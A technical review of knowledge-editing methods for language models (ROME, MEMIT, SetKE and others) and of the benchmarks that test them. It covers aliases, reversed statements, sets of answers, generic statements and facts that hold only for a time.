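ROME and MEMIT find a fact through the words that name its subject, and MEMIT accepts only one object for each subject and relation. Many facts don't fit these limits. The musician Prince was also known by his full name, Prince Rogers Nelson. Michael Jordan shares his name with a well-known computer scientist, and Steve Jobs had several occupations. In 2023 researchers began to build benchmarks for such cases and to test reversed statements. For example, if an edit changes which product a company developed, the answer to who developed that product should change too.

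### Entities and strings

Wikidata stores its facts about Prince under an identifier, so one correction applies to every name a user might search. A language model has no such identifier. When ROME edits a fact about Prince, it computes the key from the string "Prince" and optimizes the answer to prompts containing that string.

An edit to a string can miss an alias, so the model gives the new answer for "Prince" and the old one for "Prince Roger Nelson". It can also affect other subjects with the same name, so an edit about the basketball player changes answers about the computer scientist who shares his name. CounterFact's paraphrases can't reveal a missed alias because they repeat the subject's name. Its neighborhood prompts can reveal the second problem only if a neighbor has the same name as the edited subject.

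Word order should affect how ROME's edits apply when two people share a name. ROME reads the key at the last token of the name, so the key depends only on the name and the words before it. Suppose the edit was to the athlete Michael Jordan. In "Michael Jordan, the computer scientist, was born in", the description comes too late to affect the key, so the key is about the same as the athlete's and the layer returns nearly the full edited value. In "The computer scientist Michael Jordan was born in", the earlier description can shift the key and weaken the edit. Later layers have the whole prompt in both cases and might still recover the right answer, but ROME does nothing to ensure this.

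### RippleEdits and its six tests

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) includes aliases in a broader test of what should and shouldn't change after an edit. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, has six criteria, which the paper illustrates with an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Criterion | Requirement | Example |
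|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from the edit change with it | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
| Compositionality I | The model can combine the edit with facts about the new object | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The model can reach the edited subject through another entity | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe |
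| Subject aliasing | The edit holds under the subject's other names | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Other correct objects of the same relation remain | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Relation specificity | Unaffected facts about the subject remain | Prince's mother is the same |

Cohen and colleagues built the questions from 54 Wikidata relations. For each relation, they wrote a sentence template, listed the other relations that depend on it, and wrote rules for working out the new answers. These dependencies are not always obvious. In the Prince example, a new sibling leaves his mother unchanged, but under one of their rules a person has the same mother as his sibling, so Prince would get a new mother.

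Half of the 4,000 edits are facts from Wikidata entries that changed in the months after July 2022, so older models would not have learned them. The other half are false statements, 1,000 about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 about popular ones. The average number of questions per edit ranges from about 19 to 27 across the subsets. Cohen and colleagues scored an editor only on edits that had worked, using only questions whose original answers the model could already give. An answer counted as correct if any known name of the expected object appeared in the first 20 tokens.

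They tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT against a simple form of in-context editing, which leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact before the question, in a sentence that begins "Imagine that". These are the results of the three parameter editors on GPT-2 XL for four of the criteria, in percent, averaged over the three subsets:

| Editor | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Relation specificity |
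|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | 39.1 | 17.0 | 13.6 | 34.4 |
| ROME | 26.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.6 |
| MEMIT | 29.0 | 35.3 | 39.1 | 39.1 |

Every edit in this table had worked on its own prompt, so the low scores come from related facts. Across all models and subsets, the parameter editors averaged between 38% and 66% on the six criteria. In-context editing beat ROME by more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model, and by 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The comparison isn't exact, because each editor was scored on its own successful edits, but 29 points is a large difference. In-context editing has a clear advantage here because the model can use the new fact in the prompt to answer any question, whereas ROME optimizes the answer to only one.

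Logical generalization was harder for popular subjects. With ROME on GPT-J, accuracy was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones, perhaps because a popular subject has more related facts to update. Cohen and colleagues also read 200 failed answers for each combination of editor and model they examined. On LLaMA, only 20.5% of ROME's failures and 11% of the in-context failures repeated the old answer. The model more often gave an answer like "unknown", in 45% of ROME's failures and 71% of the in-context ones.

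Subject aliasing was the easiest criterion, with scores of at least 86.8% in every setting. This shows that edits often carry over to familiar aliases, but it probably overstates how well they do so for aliases in general. The filter should have removed any question where the model didn't connect the alias with the original fact. Aliases like "Prince Roger Nelson" also contain the name the editor used, which makes them easier to match than a nickname that shares no words with it.

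Preservation scores need more caution. There is only about one preservation question for every two edits, and the scores vary widely. MEMIT on GPT-2 XL kept the other objects 100% of the time in the recent and popular subsets but only 20% of the time in the random one. The questions, which take the form "The award received by X which is not Y is", also help the model by ruling out the new object, Y. A single match is enough to pass, so an edit that makes the model forget four of a scientist's five awards can still score 100%.

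### Aliases and shared names at larger scale

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UNIEDIT*, built a much larger set of 311,142 edits from Wikidata, covering 25 fields from astronomy to sports science. Each edit has one question whose answer should reflect it and one whose answer should stay the same. Some questions replace the subject with an alias. For example, after an edit that makes geotechnical engineering a branch of construction engineering, the model should give the same answer for "geotechnics". For other questions, an alias of the object counts as correct, such as "August Hugo Distler" for the composer Hugo Distler.

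UniEdit can also combine criteria in one question. One edit places a genetic variant on human chromosome 3. The test question asks for the variant on the same chromosome as a certain gene, and the expected answer is another name for the variant. The model has to follow two links, reverse the edited relation and use an alias. Most editors did worse on new wording combined with aliases than on new wording alone.

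Overall, editors in the ROME family do poorly on questions whose answers should reflect the edit. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the unedited model scored 51.8%, ROME 51.4% and AlphaEdit, a later editor designed to protect stored associations, 55.1%. SERAC scored 83.7%, and IKE, which puts the edit and some worked examples in the prompt, scored 89.5%. These figures combine aliases with paraphrases, reversals and multi-step questions, so it is unclear from them how much of the difficulty comes from names. The scoring is also lenient, because a token counts as correct if it is among the model's five most likely choices.

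In many of UniEdit's published examples, the edit sentence lists the alias in brackets after the main name. This favors editors that include the sentence in the model's input, because the sentence links the two names. A user who corrects a fact may supply only one name, and then the model must already have learned that the other refers to the same thing.

Neither RippleEdits nor UniEdit has a criterion for different entities with the same name. The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*. They fine-tuned models on false facts and counted how often correct answers about connected entities became wrong. They also checked whether similar names explained these errors, as when an update about Apple Inc. causes a wrong answer about Apple Corps.

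| Similarity of the two names (0 to 1) | Share of pairs | Answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 27.5% | 35.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 62.5% | 35.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 9.2% | 39.2% |
| 0.8 and above | 0.8% | 63.5% |

Very similar names carried a much higher risk, but they were too rare to explain most of the errors. When Zhang and colleagues compared only facts at the same distance from the same update, the correlation between similarity and damage was near zero. The high figure in the last row may therefore partly reflect which updates those pairs came from. The experiment also used fine-tuning, so it doesn't test the prediction from ROME's keys. In addition, most of the names were similar rather than identical.

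### Editing in one direction, asking in the other

Meng and colleagues had already noted that a ROME edit works in only one direction. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) introduced BAKE, a benchmark that tests for this limit. The "reversal curse" is the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". After an edit that teaches a model "Paris is the capital of England", BAKE tests whether the model answers "Paris" when asked for the capital of England.

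A reverse question can have several answers, so Xu and colleagues sorted relations into four classes by how many objects a subject can have and how many subjects an object can have.

| Class | Example | Answers to the reverse question | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Paris is the capital of France | One | Open question and yes-or-no |
| One-to-many | Apple developed the iPhone | One | Open question and yes-or-no |
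| Many-to-one | *The Trial* was written by Kafka | Several | Yes-or-no only |
| Many-to-many | An actor appeared in a film | Several | Yes-or-no only |

Asked what Kafka wrote, a model could correctly answer *The Castle*, which would reveal nothing about an edit to *The Trial*. A yes-or-no question about one book avoids this. Xu and colleagues also removed every edit whose reversed form the model already accepted, so an unedited model scores zero on the reverse tests. These are the results for Llama 3, in percent, on the relations that allow both kinds of question:

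| Editor | Edited direction | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| MEMIT | 97.7 | 0.2 | 28.9 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| IKE | 98.0 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

Parameter editing almost never changed the answer to the open question. This is expected from ROME's equations, because the edit changes what a layer returns for the key of "Paris", but the subject of the reverse question is England, which has a different key. Xu and colleagues found that most editors didn't make the new reverse answer more likely, and the probability of the old one hardly changed. IKE does much better because the new fact is in the prompt and the model can use it in either direction. Adding in-context examples after a ROME or MEMIT edit also improved the reverse scores, though not to IKE's level.

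The yes-or-no results are harder to interpret. The correct answer after every edit is "yes", so an editor that only made the model agree more often would also score higher. Questions whose correct answer is "no" would distinguish such an editor from one that made the intended edit.

The open questions also rest on the assumption that the new answer replaces the old one. In one example, the edit makes Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love". Asked who wrote the song, the edited models still named Ed Cobb, and Xu and colleagues counted this as a failure. But songs often have two writers, and the edit didn't exclude Cobb as one of them. Whether a new answer rules out the old one depends on the relation. Still, the near-zero scores show that Carmichael's name didn't come up, so the edit did fail to carry over.

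### Four ways to change a set of answers

The Carmichael example shows that a triple can be an ambiguous instruction. Suppose a model gives Steve Jobs's occupations as businessman, inventor and designer, and a user submits the triple (Steve Jobs, occupation, engineer). The user could want any of three results. A triple can't express a fourth kind of change, removing an answer, because a removal has no new object.

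| Change | Occupations afterwards | Must appear | Must disappear | Must stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace inventor with engineer | Businessman, engineer, designer | Engineer | Inventor | Businessman, designer |
| Add engineer | Businessman, inventor, designer, engineer | Engineer | None | All three |
| Remove inventor | Businessman, designer | None | Inventor | Businessman, designer |
| Replace the whole set | Engineer | Engineer | All three | None |

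Cohen and colleagues distinguish replacing an object from adding one to a set, which is why RippleEdits has a preservation test. CounterFact always requires the new object to become more probable than the old one, which is reasonable for a replacement but not for an addition, since a person can be both an engineer and a businessman.

ROME's objective has the same bias. Its first term, $-\log p(o^*)$, is smallest when $p(o^*)=1$, which leaves no probability for any other answer. If an editor instead gave equal weight to $n$ correct objects, it would minimize

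$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(o_j)$$

Because the probabilities can't add up to more than 1, the minimum is at $p(o_j)=1/n$. After a perfect addition, each of Jobs's four occupations would have a probability of 25%, and the new one would tie with the old ones. (This assumes that each occupation is a single token and that the model gives only one answer. A model can also write out a list, and then the test should check the whole list.)

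UniEdit also checks whether an edit erases other correct answers, and it can do so from the object's side. In one of its edits, David Allman is the discoverer of the transitional B cell, a type of immune cell. Wikidata also lists Michael Cancro as a discoverer, so the model should still name the cell when asked what Cancro discovered. Lists of presidents also contain several names, but each name applies to a different period.

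### Editing the set as a whole

To edit a set, an editor needs all of its members in the request. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SetKE*, therefore replace the single object with a set and write the edit as

$$(s,r,O)\rightarrow(s,r,O^*)$$

One example is the Roman Empire, which extended over Europe and Asia. A request to replace Europe with Africa lists both the old set {Europe, Asia} and the new set {Africa, Asia}. If the request named only Africa, the editor could overwrite both answers.

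Existing benchmarks contained few such cases. Wei and colleagues found 315 triples that share a subject and relation but differ in their object in a CounterFact sample of 10,000, and none in a zsRE sample of the same size. They also report that only 5.9% of the CounterFact sample is free of overlap, but most of the overlap they count is between triples with the same relation and object, such as two athletes who play the same sport, which doesn't give any subject a second answer.

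In a first experiment, they compared 500 CounterFact triples with overlap to 500 without, and most editors did worse on the overlapping ones. They had counted only 315 triples with several answers, so the 500 overlapping triples probably included other kinds of overlap, and the comparison provides little evidence about sets of answers.

The paper's own dataset, EditSet, is a better test. It covers 710 Wikidata relations, and the experiments use about 40,900 records from 31 common ones. Each record has one subject, one relation and at least three objects. GPT-4 wrote the prompts for the new answers, the paraphrases and the neighboring facts.

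SetKE keeps MEMIT's formula for changing the weights but calculates the target differently. It first matches each wanted answer $y_j$ with one of the model's current answers, choosing the matching $\pi$ with the lowest total cost:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\min_{\pi}\sum_{j}-P_{\pi(j)}(y_j)$$

Here $P_{\pi(j)}(y_j)$ is the probability of the wanted answer $y_j$ at the position of the current answer matched with it. In the Roman example, the matching should pair Asia with Asia and put Africa in Europe's place. SetKE finds the matching with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. It then searches for one change to the hidden state that makes all the wanted answers likely, using a penalty like ROME's to protect the model's description of the subject.

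This joint search matters because separate edits to the same subject and relation share a key, which makes MEMIT average their values, and also share the whole prompt. Later layers can at least use the words of the relation to tell an edit about a person's sport from one about their birthplace, but they have nothing to distinguish two edits that add Europe and Asia to the same answer.

These are the results for 10,000 EditSet edits on GPT-2 XL, in percent:

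| Editor | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 65.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 55.2 |
| MEND | 89.6 | 81.6 | 18.5 | 38.8 |
| MEMIT | 61.1 | 55.1 | 54.1 | 56.6 |
| ROME | 75.3 | 73.6 | 53.6 | 65.9 |
| SetKE | 95.9 | 91.7 | 54.1 | 75.3 |

SetKE raises efficacy by 35 points over MEMIT with the same specificity. Every editor did worse as the number of objects grew, and ROME and MEMIT declined the most. In another test, on GPT-J, Wei and colleagues joined the objects into one long string and made a single edit instead of separate ones. MEMIT's efficacy rose from 67.5% to 82.3%, though its specificity fell from 47.7% to 40.3%. The gain from even this crude method supports the view that separate edits were interfering with each other.

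But the scores are the same ones earlier researchers used for single objects. They show that the requested answers became likely, but not that the model would list all of them and nothing else. An editor that added Africa without removing Europe could still score well.

### Questions that depend on a set

Cheng, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *COMPKE*, test edited sets through questions that need several steps. They describe any change from an old set $O$ to a new set $O'$ with three operations:

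$$O_{\text{added}}=O'\setminus O,\qquad O_{\text{deleted}}=O\setminus O',\qquad O_{\text{kept}}=O\cap O'$$

Together these cover all four changes to Steve Jobs's occupations. CompKE has 11,924 questions built from 37 Wikidata relations, and about 81% of the questions involve one edit. In one example, the film *Christine* was shot in Los Angeles and *Pacific Heights* in San Francisco and Los Angeles. An edit adds San Francisco and New York to the locations for *Christine*. The question asks where both films were shot, so the answer should change from Los Angeles to San Francisco and Los Angeles. A model that repeated the edited list would wrongly include New York.

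Cheng and colleagues measured the share of new answers a model gave and the share of old answers it kept, and averaged the two. They compared ROME and MEMIT with MeLLo and PokeMQA. The last two store edits outside the model, split each question into smaller ones and add the relevant edits to the prompt. The table shows the best editor for each model when edits were made one at a time, and also shows MeLLo for the two smaller models. All figures are percentages.

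| Model | Editor | New answers | Kept answers | Average | Average with 3,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MEMIT | 29.4 | 27.7 | 28.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MeLLo | 17.8 | 13.4 | 15.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MEMIT | 4.9 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MeLLo | 14.1 | 18.0 | 16.0 | 11.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | MeLLo | 49.2 | 44.9 | 47.1 | 35.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | PokeMQA | 36.6 | 42.3 | 39.5 | 31.7 |

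The average can hide how a method fails. On Llama, MEMIT beat MeLLo mainly by keeping old answers, which a model that ignored the edit would also do. It supplied fewer than one in twenty of the new answers. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite problem on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B. MEMIT did well there largely because the edited model repeated the new information in reply to any related question, whether or not it belonged in the answer.

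Cheng and colleagues define removing an answer as one of the three basic operations, but neither score falls when a model continues to give a deleted answer. Precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, would detect both this failure and the repeated edits.

The low scores also have causes unrelated to sets. Small models often failed to follow the instructions that MeLLo and PokeMQA rely on. MeLLo, with its original example prompts, sometimes skipped the step of finding what two lists have in common, because none of the examples included that step. CompKE shows that editors struggle with realistic questions, but it doesn't isolate how much of the difficulty comes from having several answers.

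### Leaving out relations with several answers

Many researchers avoid these problems by choosing facts with one answer. To study how updates damage other facts, Zhang and colleagues built a collection of 432,562 Wikipedia facts with 39 types of relation. They kept a subject and relation only if there was one correct or main object, and excluded relations with several equally good answers. This rule would exclude a relation like "has child".

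The rule makes errors easy to count. Suppose a model names one of a woman's two daughters before an update and the other afterwards. If the dataset listed only the first daughter, the second answer would count as an error even though it is correct. When only one object is correct and the wording stays the same, a changed answer is much more likely to be a real error. Pairs with a main object can still be miscounted, because a switch to a less prominent but correct answer would count as wrong.

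Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, train small models on data about an invented world. Each subject has exactly one object for each of six relations. Subjects, relations and objects have separate vocabularies, so their names cannot overlap, and every wrong answer is easy to detect. Iofinova and Alistarh choose this precision over realism and leave the effects of overlapping tokens to later work.

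Filtering removes the cases in which an edit could erase one correct answer while inserting another. If an edit adds a third child to a family but erases the first two from the model, a benchmark without the relation "has child" can't detect the loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure vulnerability only for facts with one answer, and it could be higher or lower for facts with several.

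## Common sense and general statements (from 2023)

A triple about Steve Jobs or the Roman Empire concerns one individual thing, while "Birds can fly" concerns a kind. A database can store both in the same format, the second as (bird, capable of, flying), but the format doesn't show what the statement implies about sparrows, penguins or a bird no one has described yet. In 2023 researchers began to apply MEMIT and similar editors to statements about kinds, and they had to decide which of a model's other answers each edit should change.

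### Exceptions and percentages

Philosophers and linguists call sentences like "birds can fly" generics. Penguins make "all birds can fly" false, but they don't make the generic false. "Most birds can fly" looks like a better paraphrase, and it happens to be true as well. The same paraphrase fails for other generics:

- "Ducks lay eggs" is true, although only adult females lay them. "Ducks are female" is false, although every duck that lays eggs is female.
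- "Mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true, although few mosquitoes do.
- "People are right-handed" sounds wrong, although most people are.

No percentage can mark the point where a generic becomes true, because the false duck sentence fits at least as many ducks as the true one. Philosophers disagree about why one is true and the other false. Some appeal to what is normal for the kind, and others give extra weight to striking or dangerous properties. "Birds can fly" gives a reason to expect that an unfamiliar bird flies but does not guarantee it, whereas a scientific law is supposed to hold in every case it covers.

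### Typical, plausible and true

*Joint Reasoning for Multi-Faceted Commonsense Knowledge* (Chalier, Razniewski and Weikum, 2020) pointed out a related problem with common-sense databases, which ranked statements by a single confidence score. That score doesn't show whether a property belongs to all members of a kind or only to some. The paper's system, DICE, scores each statement on four scales.

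| Scale | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | The property holds for at least some members in some circumstances | Hyenas drink milk (as cubs) |
| Typicality | It holds for most members in most circumstances | Hyenas eat meat |
| Remarkability | It sets the kind apart from closely related kinds | Hyenas eat carcasses |
| Salience | Most people would mention it if asked about the kind | Lions hunt in packs |

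"Hyenas drink milk" is valid but not typical, so typicality differs from truth. Typicality also doesn't fully capture generics, because DICE's definition requires most members to have the property, and "ducks lay eggs" would fail that test.

Chalier and colleagues also stopped using triples. In "lions live in prides", the relation could be "live", "live in" or the whole phrase, and the choice is arbitrary. Wikidata can standardize a relation like date of birth, but everyday properties are too varied for that. For example, "prey on antelopes" and "hunt and kill antelopes" are similar but not identical in meaning. DICE therefore stores only a concept and a property.

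It then connects the concepts through rules. One of them passes typical properties down from a kind $s_1$ to any narrower kind $s_2$:

$$\text{Typical}(s_1,p)\Rightarrow\text{Typical}(s_2,p)$$

DICE gives each rule a weight, so strong evidence about a narrower kind can override the rule that it inherits the properties of a broader kind. Evidence that penguins can't fly, for example, can override the inference that they fly because birds do. The upward rule is weaker, because a property typical of lions only has to be plausible for big cats. "Lions live in prides" therefore doesn't imply that big cats in general live in prides.

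### Editing plausibility judgments

MEMIT's usual test, in which a model completes a sentence, works badly for common sense because "People eat" has many good endings. Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, instead gave the model a complete subject, verb and object and had it label the statement true or false. Their datasets were PEP3k, with 3,062 statements about physical events, and 20Q, with 5,096 statements that crowd workers wrote during games of twenty questions.

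The label is meant to record whether something is plausible, even if it is rare, such as a man swallowing a paintball. Some labels seem to reflect what is typical instead. For example, 20Q labels "Furnishings make noise" as false, although chairs creak.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL had near-chance accuracy, 51% on PEP3k and 52% on 20Q, and causal tracing showed no clear pattern. Fine-tuning on part of the data raised its accuracy to 77% and 74%. Gupta and colleagues then repeated the tracing with noise added to the subject, the verb or the object. Restoring early hidden states at the last token of the corrupted word now had a strong effect. Much of this effect came from MLPs, as it does for facts about individuals, but in earlier layers. Because the pattern appeared only after fine-tuning, it may show where fine-tuning placed the true-or-false decision rather than where GPT-2 stored common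 sense during its original training.

Their editor, MEMIT-CSK, changes MEMIT in two ways. It can compute the key at the last token of the subject, verb or object, while MEMIT uses only the subject. It also considers more sets of layers. MEMIT edits five layers ending at the one with the strongest traced effect. Suppose the effects in layers 1 to 9 are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. MEMIT would edit layers 1 to 5, whose effects average 0.22. Layers 4 to 8 average 0.38, so MEMIT-CSK tries them too, along with some shorter ranges, and keeps the set that works best on validation data.

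In the main experiment, Gupta and colleagues corrected the fine-tuned model's mistakes on a separate test set. They compared editing with a second round of fine-tuning on the same mistakes, stopped either at the best test score or after a fixed number of passes. These are the results for GPT-2 XL, in percent. "Fixed" is the share of wrong answers that became right, and "broken" is the share of right answers that became wrong.

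| Repair method | PEP3k F1 | Fixed | Broken | 20Q F1 | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.5 | 0 | 0 | 75.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning, stopped early | 80.9 | 50.8 | 9.8 | 77.4 | 31.0 | 7.8 |
| Fine-tuning, fixed length | 56.9 | 98.9 | 55.3 | 48.0 | 88.6 | 65.0 |
| Editing at the subject | 84.7 | 77.2 | 13.0 | 86.5 | 65.7 | 6.9 |
| Editing at the verb | 91.9 | 88.3 | 7.0 | 79.0 | 35.9 | 7.1 |
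| Editing at the object | 86.7 | 72.8 | 9.0 | 88.1 | 76.6 | 8.2 |

On GPT-2 XL, the best edits beat early-stopped fine-tuning by 11.0 points on PEP3k and 10.7 on 20Q. The paper's abstract reports the same gains for GPT-2 Large, but the detailed results for that model show about 8.2 points on each dataset. The 10.7-point gain on 20Q is also slightly inflated, because it comes from editing at the object, which did best only on the test set. Editing at the subject did better on the validation data, and choosing the token on that basis would have given a gain of 9.1 points.

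These scores include the statements the editor was correcting, so they measure both the mistakes it fixed and the new ones it caused. They don't show whether the model became better at judging new statements.

### Neighbors that should and shouldn't change

To test how an edit affects other statements, Gupta and colleagues built a probe set by having GPT-3 write variations on 646 statements that both GPT-2 models had judged wrongly. If an edit makes the model accept "Soil absorbs oil", the model should also accept "Dirt absorbs oil" and "Soil absorbs grease". Its answers to "Rocks absorb oil" and "Soil absorbs fire" should not change. The probe set also includes paraphrases and short chains of reasons, such as "Soil is porous, so it can absorb oil".

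The results depend on which word the editor used for its key. The table gives GPT-2 XL's 20Q scores in percent. The first two columns show how often unaffected neighbors kept their old answers, and the other three show how often affected neighbors received the corrected answer.

| Editing at | New subject, unaffected | New object, unaffected | Subject synonym | Verb synonym | Object synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
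| No edit | 100 | 100 | 33.0 | 24.8 | 29.4 |
| Subject | 87.2 | 71.0 | 34.5 | 57.5 | 58.8 |
| Verb | 90.2 | 83.2 | 37.4 | 29.8 | 47.3 |
| Object | 76.2 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 60.4 | 33.8 |

An edit at the subject carries over when a synonym replaces the verb or object, but when a synonym replaces the subject, the score is barely higher than without an edit. An edit at the verb or object is similarly weak when a synonym replaces that word. A key tied to one word should produce this pattern, since "dirt" and "soil" have different keys. For the same reason, an edit at the subject does more damage to unrelated statements that keep the subject than to those that replace it.

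Editing hardly changed how often the model accepted the supporting reasons. On PEP3k, the unedited model accepted 31.1% of them, and the edited models accepted between 31.1% and 35.9%. Early-stopped fine-tuning reached 55.7%, but a model that agreed more often would also score higher, as with BAKE's yes-or-no questions. An editor can therefore correct "Soil absorbs oil" without making the model accept that soil is porous.

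### Changing a definition

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, edited the definitions of concepts. Their benchmark, ConceptEdit, has 452 concepts from the DBpedia knowledge base, and each edit replaces one concept's definition with another's. For example, "military person" might receive the definition of "jockey", someone who rides horses in races. In the harder half of the benchmark, the new definition comes from an unrelated part of the concept hierarchy, so "military person" might be defined as a place where people live.

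If the edit works fully, former members should no longer belong to the concept. Wang and colleagues measured this by asking whether, for instance, Victoria University Press belongs to the category "publisher", before and after an edit to that concept. Their score, Instance Change, subtracts the share of "yes" answers after the edit from the share before it. These are the results for the easier half, in percent:

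| Editor | Llama-2: efficacy | Llama-2: Instance Change | Mistral: efficacy | Mistral: Instance Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 0.7 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| ROME | 92.5 | 32.7 | 96.5 | 10.6 |
| MEMIT | 91.2 | 30.8 | 95.2 | 16.8 |
| New definition in the prompt | 89.2 | 3.8 | 90.2 | 0.4 |

The highest Instance Change in any setting was 35.6%. After fine-tuning, both models could reproduce the new definition but still sorted things into the old categories. The efficacy score also overstates success, because it checks each token separately, while a small error in text the model generates itself can change what follows. When Llama-2 generated definitions freely after fine-tuning, GPT-4 judged 366 of them closer to the new definition and 71 closer to the old.

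Instance Change measures whether members leave the concept but not whether new ones join, so it doesn't test whether a jockey is now a military person. A model that answered "no" to every question would therefore score well. The prompt also begins with two solved examples, one of which places an Italian publishing house in the category "publisher". After an edit to "publisher", that example contradicts the new definition, which may partly explain the poor results of in-context editing. The source data are also noisy, with an infantry regiment and a civil war listed as members of "military person".

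Even so, the near-zero scores for fine-tuning are hard to dismiss. Wang and colleagues suggest a possible cause, based on causal tracing. For "publisher", answering questions that link an instance to its concept depended heavily on attention in the first ten layers, but ROME and MEMIT change only MLPs.

ConceptEdit should be an easier test than one based on generic statements, which allow exceptions. A definition determines what belongs to a concept, so every instance has a right answer.

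Repeated concept edits also appear to do more damage than factual ones. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) applied ROME to Llama-2 one edit at a time and tested all the earlier edits at the end. On ConceptEdit, efficacy was 49% after 20 edits, 28% after 100 and 10% after 200. After 200 edits, the model also scored zero on three of four general tasks, including reasoning. They report that performance after 100 factual edits was still relatively high. Their method, which limits the largest changes to the weight matrix, kept efficacy at 36% after 200 concept edits.

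The ConceptEdit paper concludes that conceptual knowledge is more abstract and harder to edit, but length could also explain the difference. Definitions in ConceptEdit average 13 tokens and run to 45, while most zsRE answers have fewer than 10. Comparing the definitions with long factual answers would help separate the two explanations, as would testing more than one editor and model.

### One household's butter knife

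*CaseEdit* (Reddy and Kuo, 2025) covers common sense that varies from home to home. Its dataset has 900 edits to the usual use, properties or location of household objects. GPT-4o mini generated an unusual place for each object, then a fact to match. For example, a butter knife kept in a garage toolbox is used to tighten screws instead of to spread butter. The test is multiple choice, with the new answer, the old one and three distractors.

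After 50 edits in a row, AlphaEdit led with 93% efficacy and 91% generalization, compared with 90% and 87% for MEMIT. But the model remained uncertain. A single AlphaEdit edit raised the average probability of the new answer from 14% to only 37%, and after 100 edits it was 29%. The efficacy and generalization scores don't reflect this uncertainty, because an answer can rank first among five options with a probability of 37%. The results should also be treated with caution because the study reports two different sizes for the main model and gives the unedited model a score of zero for leaving unrelated facts unchanged.

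The edits treat a fact about one object as a fact about its kind. The question "What do I use my butter knife for?" concerns one household, but the edit changes what the model says about butter knives in general. A visitor who asks what a butter knife is for should still be told that it spreads butter, and so should the owner, since a knife that tightens screws can still spread. Reddy and Kuo count "spreading" as a wrong answer, as if the new use replaced the old one.

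### Sparrows, penguins and an unfamiliar bird

Suppose a model answers "no" when asked whether birds can fly, and an edit corrects this answer. Before the edit, the model also answers "no" for every individual bird, including Pip, a bird it has no other information about. The table lists the answers the model should give after the edit and two ways the edit could go wrong.

| Question | Correct result | Edit spreads to every bird | Edit changes one sentence |
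|---|---|---|---|
| Can birds fly? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can sparrows fly? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can penguins fly? | No | Yes | No |
| Can Pip fly? | Probably | Yes | No |

Efficacy is perfect in all three columns. If a benchmark lists sparrows, penguins and Pip as affected neighbors, it expects three answers of "yes". The model that lets penguins fly scores 100%, while the correct one scores 67%. If the benchmark lists all three as unaffected, the model that changed one sentence scores 100% and the correct one 33%. (Both calculations count "probably" as "yes".)

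Existing benchmarks don't reliably separate the cases a general statement covers from its exceptions, as a careful author would do by hand. When Gupta and colleagues had GPT-3 write affected neighbors, their instructions allowed it to replace the subject with a narrower kind while keeping the original label. "Penguins fly" would therefore be a permitted variation of "Birds fly", with "true" as the expected answer. CounterFact's neighborhood prompts have the opposite bias, because an editing method scores better on them by leaving other subjects unchanged.

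The editing methods can't make the distinction either. Nothing in ROME's formula makes the key for "birds" overlap less with the key for "penguins" than with the key for "sparrows".

A suitable test would record the expected answer for each kind of bird and check that the model still treats "all birds can fly" as false. It would also ask whether Pip can fly, then ask again after adding that Pip is a penguin. The answer should change from "probably" to "no", and the model should still treat "birds can fly" as true.

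## Facts that hold only for a time (from late 2023)

John Tory was mayor of Toronto from December 2014 to February 2023, and Olivia Chow took office that July. A model trained before the change will name Tory, and the usual edit replaces the object of (Toronto, head of government, John Tory) with Olivia Chow. If someone then asks in 2024 who the mayor is, the model answers correctly. But the triple has no field for dates, and if the edit affects every prompt about Toronto's mayor, the model also wrongly names Chow as the mayor in 2020.

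Treating the two names as a set of answers doesn't solve this, because Tory and Chow were never mayor of Toronto at the same time, whereas Steve Jobs could have several occupations at once.

### Corrections and updates

In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) distinguish corrections to a model, which replace a falsehood, from updates, which record a change in the world. De Cao and colleagues' edit to "Windhoek" is a correction. Namibia's capital was never called "Namibia", so the edit should change the answer about 2020 as well as the answer about today. The edit from Tory to Chow is an update, so it should change the answer about 2024 but not the answer about 2020.

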